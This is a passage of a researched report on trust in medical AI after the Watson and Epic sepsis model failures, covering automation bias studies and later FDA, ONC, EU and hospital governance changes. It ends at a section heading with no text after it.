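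Saria went on to found Bayesian Health. In May 2026, the company announced that its continuous AI sepsis monitor was the first to receive FDA clearance, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, she says that a strong result on past records is only a starting point, and that whether software helps patients depends on adoption by doctors and continued monitoring.

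Epic's rebuilt model has performed well in prospective tests in several health systems, but none of those tests measured its effect on deaths. Hospitals that haven't yet switched could still measure that effect by turning on the new version ward by ward in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did.

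## What the failures did to the trust of clinicians and patients

There is good evidence that clinicians came to distrust particular alerts. This matters because even a good sepsis model depends on clinicians responding to its alerts, and many of them have spent years dismissing worse ones. There is much less evidence of broader distrust. Critics often say that the early deployments damaged trust in medical AI as a whole, which is plausible but combines several kinds of trust. A nurse may distrust one alert, a hospital may distrust the company that sold it, a patient may distrust the hospital that uses it, and any of them may distrust medical AI in general.

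No study appears to have measured trust both before and after either the Watson reports of 2017 and 2018 or the Michigan sepsis paper of 2021. Their effect on trust has to be judged from later surveys, hospital records and experiments.

### Trust in particular products

Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022), in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, interviewed 15 nurses, doctors and other clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania about a possible new sepsis warning. The health system had already used two versions of an early-warning system, and the clinicians remembered its alerts as too frequent and often wrong. One admitted dismissing alerts just to clear the screen. The interviews ended by March 2021, before the Michigan paper came out, so the clinicians' distrust came from working with alerts rather than reading about them.

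*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* surveyed 80 trainee doctors at another academic health system, which had a sepsis alert and an accompanying "sepsis advisor". Of the 80, 42 called both tools unhelpful and 13 called both helpful. Among the 67 who found fault with at least one, 75% said the tools often went off for patients who clearly didn't have sepsis, and 69% said septic patients already had the right orders by the time the alert appeared.

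Some clinicians do trust sepsis tools. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* quotes a user of Sepsis Watch, a locally built program, who thought it very good at identifying septic patients. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* reports that staff in English hospitals treated alerts as one factor among several and said the alerts helped them decide faster. Interviews like these can't show how common such views are, but they suggest that clinicians don't reject sepsis software on principle.

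In the only patient survey of any size on Watson for Oncology, most patients said their view of the hospital had improved. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Oncology Clinical Decision Support System for Multidisciplinary Teams* (Lee and Lee, 2020) surveyed 285 cancer patients at a Korean hospital, all treated by teams of specialists. Among patients whose team used Watson, 86.8% reported an improved view, compared with 71.2% of the others, and no patient reported a worse one. Doctors chose whether to use Watson, and the two groups differed in how advanced their cancers were, so Watson may not explain the gap. The survey ran from March to September 2018, and STAT reported Watson's unsafe recommendations that July, but the paper doesn't separate answers given before and after the report.

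### Alert fatigue

Most research on alert fatigue concerns simple drug warnings, which hospitals had long before they had machine learning. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite override rates of 49% to 96%. At two academic medical centres, the override rate for drug allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*.

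A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a doctor may override an alert knowing that the patient has taken the drug safely for years. Ancker and colleagues therefore tested two explanations. Clinicians might be overloaded, with too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they might become desensitized to any alert they see repeatedly. The team used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013.

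The results favoured the overload explanation. The typical clinician got about three reminders per visit and accepted 19% of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of acceptance, so a similar clinician would accept about 14% with one more reminder and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeat reminders for the same patient rose. Seeing more patients made no difference. Acceptance of drug alerts was already below 1%, so it could not fall much further.

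The evidence that clinicians grow numb to alerts over time is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, and only the one for flu vaccines showed an early peak and then a decline. Patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated. But six reminders is a small sample, and another study they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

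The team had more than a million alerts to check, so they used repeated alerts as a stand-in for useless ones and did not measure false alarms directly. They also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. Part of that drop is arithmetic rather than a sign of recovering trust, because removing alerts that pharmacists nearly always override lowers the average even if they treat the remaining alerts as before.

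Clinicians also seem to use some judgment when they dismiss alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* describes an emergency department that logged 102,887 medication alerts. Doctors there overrode 64% of the alerts, including 57% of those for the most severely ill patients and 69% of those for the least ill.

### Why people give up on an algorithm

Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to drop a program after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

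Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to see the results of their own predictions for 15 students, the model's, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model would have earned participants more money in every group, yet those who had seen its results chose it less often. Their confidence in it averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among participants who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves. The effect persisted in later experiments, which used a task where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even participants who had seen the model outperform the human were significantly less likely to choose it than those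 who had never seen it perform.

This is strong evidence that seeing errors reduces people's willingness to use an algorithm, but weaker evidence about hospitals. The participants were students and online workers. The model was also better in every experiment, so abandoning it was a mistake, whereas nobody had shown that Watson was better than an oncologist, or that Epic's original model was better than a nurse who suspected sepsis. Finally, participants had to accept or reject the model for all the predictions that counted, while a doctor can ignore one alert and act on the next. That freedom may matter, because *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

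People do not start out averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argued in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with Dietvorst's finding of aversion, because participants in his first experiment who had seen no results had more confidence in the model than in themselves.

### Following wrong advice

Clinicians can also trust a program too much. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy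 by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3.

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction, which sometimes highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith quote Jabbour as saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heat maps, and the small improvement over predictions shown without them could be due to chance. Doctors in the 1981 Stanford survey had wanted explanations above all, but explanations of this kind gave clinicians little protection against biased models.

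Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions, though not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, some of which included false AI findings.

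| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with right and wrong advice | Scans rated clear, without AI and with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% and 19.8% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% and 24.8% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% and 45.5% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

These are small studies, and a reader in an experiment has less reason to be careful than one with a real patient. The machine may also not be the main cause. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labeled as AI.

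Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on language models diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that they scored 84.9% when the advice was sound and 73.3% when the researchers had planted errors in the advice for half of the cases.

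Doctors can trust a program's wrong answers and also distrust its right ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared doctors' trust in two AI systems with whether the answers were right. With a system that reasoned without outside tools, doctors trusted 27% of the wrong answers and distrusted 53% of the right ones. With one that used tools and displayed its steps, they trusted 24% of the wrong answers and distrusted 5% of the right ones. Displaying the steps seems to have made doctors more willing to accept right answers but not much better at spotting wrong ones.

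### Trust in vendors and in hospitals

There is the least evidence about trust in vendors. Individual customers complained bitterly about Watson, but nobody seems to have surveyed hospitals on whether they trusted IBM less afterwards. Most organisations that used Epic's sepsis model stayed with Epic, and many adopted the replacement. This is weak evidence of trust, because replacing an entire record system over one faulty alert would be very expensive. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), only 14% of doctors wanted AI companies to provide their training, the lowest figure for any of the nine options, though doctors may always have felt that way.

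There is a good national survey on trust in hospitals, but only from one point in time. In *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, Nong and Platt (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,039 American adults in June and July 2023. After watching a 90-second video about AI in health care, respondents rated, from "not true" to "very true", whether they trusted their health care system to use AI responsibly and to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. The survey counted the lower two of the four ratings as low trust. By that measure, 65.8% had low trust in responsible use and 57.7% in protection from harm.

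The details behind these figures point to distrust of health care in general rather than trust damaged by AI failures. People with high trust in the health care system had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI, while people who had experienced discrimination in care had lower odds. Correctly answering a question about what AI tools can do made no clear difference. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* cites a 2023 Gallup poll in which only a third of Americans had confidence in the health care system.

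Later surveys asked different questions, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 48.5% of about 13,500 respondents were confident that AI would improve health care, and 43.6% trusted it to give accurate information about their diagnosis. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* covers 313 patients surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025 at an American safety-net system, which serves many people with little or no insurance. They viewed clinical AI favourably, but 92% stressed transparency and 82% oversight by clinicians. Fewer than half knew that AI was used in medical decision support. Patients who don't know that such software exists are unlikely to have lost trust in AI because of a faulty sepsis alert.

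*AI and Patient Trust in Health Care* (Jackson, 2026) summarises a review of interview studies with patients. The concerns it lists include privacy, opaque decisions, unclear accountability and the loss of human contact, but not past product failures.

### Doctors' use of AI since 2023

The American Medical Association has surveyed doctors about AI three times, most recently from 15 January to 2 February 2026, when 1,692 took part. It asked which of 17 uses of AI were currently part of their practice, how much of an advantage AI gave them in caring for patients, and whether its growing use made them more excited or more concerned.

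| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for at least one listed purpose | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Doctors who answered the question on use | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,342 |

The association's headline figure for 2026 is 81%, but that includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The association also warns that the surveys are not strictly comparable, because it added uses to the list and, in 2026, counted some incomplete responses. Those changes are too small to explain a near doubling in use.

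Such rapid growth is evidence against a lasting, general distrust of medical AI among doctors. They may still distrust tools like Watson or the sepsis model, because most of the growth was in other kinds of work. The share using AI to summarise research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026, while the share using it to help with diagnosis rose only from 12% to 17%. A doctor may be willing to let software draft discharge instructions but still ignore its predictions. In 2026, 40% of doctors were equally excited and concerned, and 88% said that validation and monitoring by a trusted body would be important in adopting a tool.

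The series also starts too late to test the claim properly. By 2023 IBM had sold Watson Health and Epic had replaced its model. These figures would look the same if trust had dropped in 2018 or 2021 and then recovered, or if adoption would have grown faster without the failures.

### Whether lower trust did harm

Trust in a program is useful only as far as the program deserves it. At Michigan, Epic's original model flagged few septic patients whom doctors weren't already treating promptly, so low trust in it was mostly justified. The Danish hospital that turned Watson down was also mostly right not to trust it.

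More trust can make people worse at catching errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct the wrong ones. The task was labelling data, not treating patients, but together with the clinical experiments, this result suggests that some wariness is healthy.

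Distrust becomes harmful when it carries over from a bad tool to a good one, and there are signs that it does. The Pennsylvania clinicians judged a hypothetical new warning by their memories of the old ones, and *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* lists frequent false alarms among professionals' reasons for not accepting sepsis software. If staff on the Saudi wards had dismissed their simple alert out of habit, some of their patients would probably have died. Nobody has measured how often distrust carries over in this way, so the size of the harm is unknown.

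The Pennsylvania clinicians didn't regard their distrust as permanent. They wanted to know how a new alert had been developed and what studies supported it, and they wanted it to come with a clear next step for the patient. One said that studies done at the hospital itself would be very persuasive.

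## What regulators, hospitals and journals changed

From January 2025, a federal rule required American health-record vendors to tell hospitals how their predictive tools were built and tested, much as the Pennsylvania clinicians had wanted. The government has since repealed the requirement, effective 28 December 2026.

Regulators, hospitals and medical journals have made many changes since 2016. Some came soon after a well-known failure, but they are seldom described in the documents as responses to it.

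### FDA policy on software that gives advice

The FDA has long been more lenient with software when a person checks its advice before it affects the patient. In a 1987 draft policy, it planned not to actively regulate software that left room for "competent human intervention". Diagnostic programs like QMR qualified because a doctor read the output and then decided. In 1997 Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, and Reed Gardner published *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems*. They wanted the FDA to concentrate on the riskiest programs and each hospital to set up its own software oversight committee.

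This leniency was based on the assumption that a competent person would notice bad advice. Later experiments on automation bias cast doubt on that assumption. The leniency can't have been a reaction to failed products, since hardly any hospital relied on diagnostic software at the time.

Congress wrote a similar idea into law in December 2016. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so needs no FDA review, if it meets four conditions:

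1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets them review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

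Mammography software fails the first condition because it analyzes images. Watson for Oncology could plausibly meet all four conditions in theory, although the articles it cited did not always explain its choices.

The exemption came before the bad news about Watson and the release of Epic's sepsis model. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, written after the Michigan study, notes that Epic's model reached patients without FDA review. Nobody had to tell a central body when faulty software led to poor care. The model seems not to have met the fourth condition, because a nurse can't easily check why a patient's score has risen from 5 to 7.

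In September 2022 the FDA published guidance in which it interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software that warns of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis or stroke counted as a device, as did software that gives a risk score for a specific disease. The guidance came 15 months after the Michigan paper, so a connection is plausible. But the FDA's stated concern was automation bias, which applies to accurate sepsis alerts as much as to poor ones. The FDA thought this bias more likely when software gives a single answer or the user has little time.

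Many thought the FDA had gone beyond what Congress intended, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm Frier Levitt describes a more practical objection from developers. A program had to offer several options to stay exempt, so developers felt forced to add artificial choices even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment.

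### The January 2026 revision

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. The table shows how it treats some common kinds of software before and after the change.

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a doctor several suitable treatments | Exempt if it meets the other conditions | Exempt if it meets the other conditions |
| Recommends one treatment when only one is clinically appropriate | Device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
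| Estimates future heart risk from established clinical data | Device | Can be exempt |
| Predicts an imminent event | Device | Device |
| Analyses a scan to produce findings | Device | Device |

The heart-risk and imminent-event examples come from Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. According to Covington, the revision also made it easier to offer software that drafts a summary and a proposed diagnosis from a radiologist's own written findings.

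The FDA's new leniency on single recommendations gives developers less security than an exemption would. The agency has not changed its reading of the statute and, as DLA Piper (2026) explains, can withdraw the leniency for one product or a whole category if it later decides that patients need more protection.

The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", a bigger gap that Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out. Developers therefore have to judge for themselves when only one option is appropriate, and specialists often disagree about that, as the tests of MYCIN and Watson had shown. A company that had trained its program at one hospital could sincerely believe that only one choice was appropriate.

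National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) ties the FDA's 2026 revision of its clinical decision support guidance to the administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation. No failure or new safety finding seems to have prompted it. The revision was only a partial retreat. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* found only subtle changes on time-critical software.

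Sepsis warnings therefore still officially count as devices, but practice has been uneven. Bayesian Health said its monitor was the first of its kind to be cleared. If so, hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's rebuilt model without such a clearance. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a company that seeks clearance may have to compete with one that doesn't.

The FDA has also begun to consider software that does more than advise. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI, saying the technology posed "unique risks" (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). One idea is to assess such software by its competency. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. State pilots of AI prescribing have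 already raised this issue in practice.

### The disclosure rule and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), tried to cover the software that the FDA did not review. ONC certifies electronic health records. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. HHS (2023) reported that over 96% of hospitals used certified products.

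In December 2023 ONC finalised a rule known as HTI-1. Vendors had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. For each predictive tool that a vendor supplied with its certified record, the vendor had to give users 31 pieces of information, often called a model card. These included:

- who had developed the tool and who had paid for it
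- its intended use, intended patients and known risks
- the data it had learned from
- how it had been validated, including on outside data, and how well it performed
- how the vendor would maintain and monitor it.

Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks, including risks to fairness, reliability and privacy. The rule applied whether or not the FDA regarded a tool as a device, so it covered a sepsis alert inside an electronic record. Epic, Amazon and Google had opposed the draft, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon*.

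HTI-1 would have helped hospitals spot some of the problems in Epic's original model. They could have seen whether anyone had tested it on outside data, and perhaps noticed that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis. But a vendor could comply by publishing flattering figures, as Epic could have done with the AUC it advertised.

HHS justified the rule in general terms, as a way for clinicians to judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. In the later debate over repeal, California Department of Justice (2026) cited the Michigan study more directly, in a letter urging HHS to keep the model cards. The citation is only in a footnote, though, and the letter is mostly about discrimination. Its main example is a program that used past health costs to measure need, which underestimated how ill Black patients were because they tended to have less access to care.

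ONC proposed repealing the model card requirement in December 2025, in a rule known as HTI-5. It argued that most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to use model cards, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also said that the expected savings had not appeared, that other health technology companies faced no such requirement, and that removing it would encourage innovation.

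The requirement had been in force for less than a year, which weakens the point about use. That point also concerns the wrong readers. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Regulatory Review, argues that model cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy and audit software. A nurse doesn't need to read one if a committee read it before the purchase.

Replies to California's letter are some evidence that hospitals needed the information. In August 2022 the state's attorney general began asking hospitals about bias in the decision-making software they bought. Many said they could not see how the models worked and relied on the vendor's own assessment that its tools were ethical and unbiased. The inquiry came before HTI-1 took effect, so the replies don't show whether model cards met that need.

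ONC finalised HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed 14, Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still repealed both the model cards and the risk-management duties, as proposed. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that a large majority of public comments on the model cards opposed their removal. The EHR Association (2026), the record vendors' trade group, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

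The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), cites two executive orders on deregulation and competition. HHS expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Those figures cover the whole rule, much of which concerns older technology, so they can't show what the model cards cost.

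Hospitals can still ask for the same facts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 items into purchase contracts and demand them again at each model update. A large health system may have the bargaining power for that, but a small rural hospital probably doesn't. Yesil (2026) reports in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that Epic has promised to keep publishing its documentation voluntarily. Smaller vendors have made no such general commitment.

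### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's rules on medical devices, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device even if a doctor makes the final decision, and most such software needs an assessment by an outside body. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, classifies AI that needs this assessment as high-risk, along with emergency patient triage systems.

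Under the Act, makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical records and monitor the systems after sale. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them, and those people should be aware of automation bias. Hospitals that use such a system must follow the maker's instructions and assign trained staff to oversee it.

The 2024 text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 it also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly under the device rules.

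The Act is a general law on AI and was not a response to the sepsis model. The Commission published its first draft in April 2021, two months before the Michigan paper.

### Local validation and hospital committees

Experts were recommending local validation before the sepsis model became notorious. In 2019, Fihn and colleagues wrote that medical AI would need to be tested and recalibrated when a hospital installed it and periodically afterward, whether or not anyone regulated it. Seth Hain, a co-author, worked for Epic. The advice was therefore available to the company and its customers while hospitals were installing the original model.

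The Michigan study made the advice more urgent. Pew used the study to argue that hospitals must adapt AI to their own setting, test it, and keep monitoring it. This is one of the clearest documented links between a failure and a call for reform. Epic told Pew that the Michigan researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, which was also an argument for local testing. A year later, Epic began recommending that hospitals train the new version of the model on their own data.

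Many hospitals now say they test their models. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from their electronic health record vendor. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test their models.

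An ONC analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher figures. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% monitored it after launch. Some of the rise may be real, because vendors were about to start supplying model cards and more hospitals had set up committees. But hospitals reported these figures themselves, and "evaluated" can mean anything from running a model for a few weeks without showing clinicians its output to reading a vendor's summary.

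Robert Califf, then commissioner of the FDA, said he did not believe that a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. Taken literally, this was an exaggeration, since Michigan had already validated Epic's model. But he was probably right that most hospitals lacked the staff to do this for every model they used.

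According to the same article, Stanford staff spent 115 hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability. That is under 60 hours per model, which a large hospital can manage. At that rate, a hospital with 50 models would need nearly 2,900 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's full-time work, and would have to repeat the audits as the models and patients changed.

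Repeating the tests matters because a program's performance can decline. At the University of Pennsylvania, a program predicted which cancer patients were likely to die, so that doctors would talk to them about their wishes. During the pandemic it became 7 percentage points worse at identifying these patients. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that found the decline, said the program had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient needless chemotherapy.

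More recent figures suggest that many hospitals are still poorly equipped to test AI. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes a survey in which 93% of health systems were deploying AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026) reports that the survey also found significant gaps in validation and in how hospitals measure success. The survey covers administrative software as well as clinical tools, so these gaps may be smaller for software that affects treatment.

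### The Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission

Hospitals and technology companies have tried to fill some of these gaps themselves through the Coalition for Health AI. The coalition surveyed its members in March 2025, and about 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. They particularly supported publishing models' limitations and testing for bias in real use. Respondents had already joined a group devoted to responsible AI, so the survey can't show what most hospitals want. The coalition also designed its own model card, which 36 health systems were using by the end of 2025, according to California's letter.

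In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It asks hospitals to:

- set up a formal structure for governing AI
- protect patients' privacy and tell them about AI where appropriate
- secure the data
- monitor quality after launch
- report safety incidents confidentially
- assess risks and bias
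- train the staff who use AI.

The guidance covers some of the gaps that Pew identified after the sepsis study, especially the lack of monitoring and of a shared record of incidents. The sepsis model may have prompted the guidance, but this overlap doesn't show that it did. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital could ignore it without losing accreditation. It would have more force as part of a certification scheme, and *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) was already discussing the Joint Commission's certification rules for AI in July 2026.

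Oversight by doctors may still weaken once a tool goes live. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported formal clinician oversight after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" at that point goes too far, because researchers often write their papers around the time of launch, and a hospital may have a committee that no paper mentions. But if continued oversight were standard in these projects, at least one of the 12 studies would probably have described it.

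Some hospitals have become more selective. Those at Mass General Brigham and Reid Health are among the leaders who discuss uses of AI they still refuse to deploy in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026). Other hospitals have withdrawn tools they had already bought. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) lists a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras for detecting falls at Renown. The reasons included patients ignoring a tool and new Epic features making one redundant. A hospital that drops tools for those reasons isn't necessarily getting better at judging whether software is safe.

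### Reporting standards in journals

Medical journals have tried to improve the evidence by telling researchers what to report. Three checklists cover different stages of testing.

| Checklist | Year | Type of study | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Randomised trials | 14 items on top of the usual checklist for trials |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early use with real patients | 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones |
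| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Building or testing a prediction model | 27 items, replacing a checklist from 2015 |

TRIPOD+AI asks authors to define the outcome the model predicts and explain how and when they assessed it. They should also report calibration, performance in different groups of patients, and whether others can obtain the data and code. To follow TRIPOD+AI, a paper on Epic's original sepsis model would have had to explain how Epic defined sepsis and its onset.

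DECIDE-AI focuses on the people who use the software. Researchers have to describe the users, their training, how they responded to the advice, and any errors or harm. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report the exact version of the algorithm, how they handled poor or missing data, and how the output contributed to decisions, and they should analyze the algorithm's mistakes. These details would have helped in the dispute over mammography software, where vendors said researchers had tested outdated versions.

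The checklists grew out of broad concern about incomplete and unreliable research, not one product's failure. CONSORT-AI was published two years after the reports of unsafe advice from Watson and a year before the Michigan paper.

Authors' compliance with reporting guidelines has been mixed. In *Completeness of Reporting of Clinical Prediction Models Developed Using Supervised Machine Learning*, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 papers against the older TRIPOD checklist and found that the typical paper reported only 39% of the items. Those papers dated from 2018 and 2019, so they can't show whether authors follow the 2024 version more closely.

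Trials of clinical AI seem to report more than they used to. *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana et al., 2022) found that none of 41 trials met every requirement of the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist, and 38 had not analysed the algorithm's errors. *Concordance of Randomised Controlled Trials for AI Interventions with the CONSORT-AI Reporting Guidelines* (Martindale et al., 2024) found that the typical trial among 65 reported 90% of the items. Both results can be true, because a trial can report most items and still leave out an important one. Only ten of the 65 trials said they had used the checklist, and only three of the 52 journals that published them explicitly endorsed or required it.

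Even perfect compliance with reporting checklists would have a limited effect on what hospitals buy. A checklist makes it easier to judge a study's quality, but it can't fix a weak study. It also doesn't apply to a vendor that puts its figures in product documents and never submits a paper. Hospitals found Epic's figures for the original sepsis model in such documents.

### Arguments for stricter and looser rules

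Critics who think the rules are too weak have a strong case on monitoring. The Regulatory Review argues that the FDA's system was never designed to track how an AI product's performance changes after it reaches the market. Much clinical AI is also outside the agency's oversight, including many models that hospitals build themselves. HTI-1 covered only software supplied through certified records, but it required vendors to say how they would maintain and update a tool. With its repeal, no federal rule requires vendors to keep checking the predictive tools that the FDA does not regulate.

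Nonalgorithmic gives an example of what outside checking can reveal, though from insurance rather than treatment. Medicare has been testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain care in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. The public knows this only because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release.

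The case for looser rules is strongest where a requirement adds work without improving the advice. A program should not have to list inferior treatments to avoid being classed as a device, and model cards don't protect patients if nobody reads them. Delaying software that works can also harm patients, and the simple alert on the Saudi wards seems to have worked. But supporters of deregulation have offered little evidence that these rules kept useful tools from patients, and hospitals adopted predictive software rapidly while the rules were in force.

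The looser rules also leave more of the testing to hospitals, many of which can't afford it. Shared comparisons would reduce that burden. Scientific American describes a study at Yale that ran six early-warning systems on the same patients' data and found large differences between them. The comparison took a supercomputer several days. A small hospital couldn't repeat it, but could use the results to choose a product, then use its limited staff time to test that product on its own patients.

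## Language models used by clinicians, 2023 to 2026

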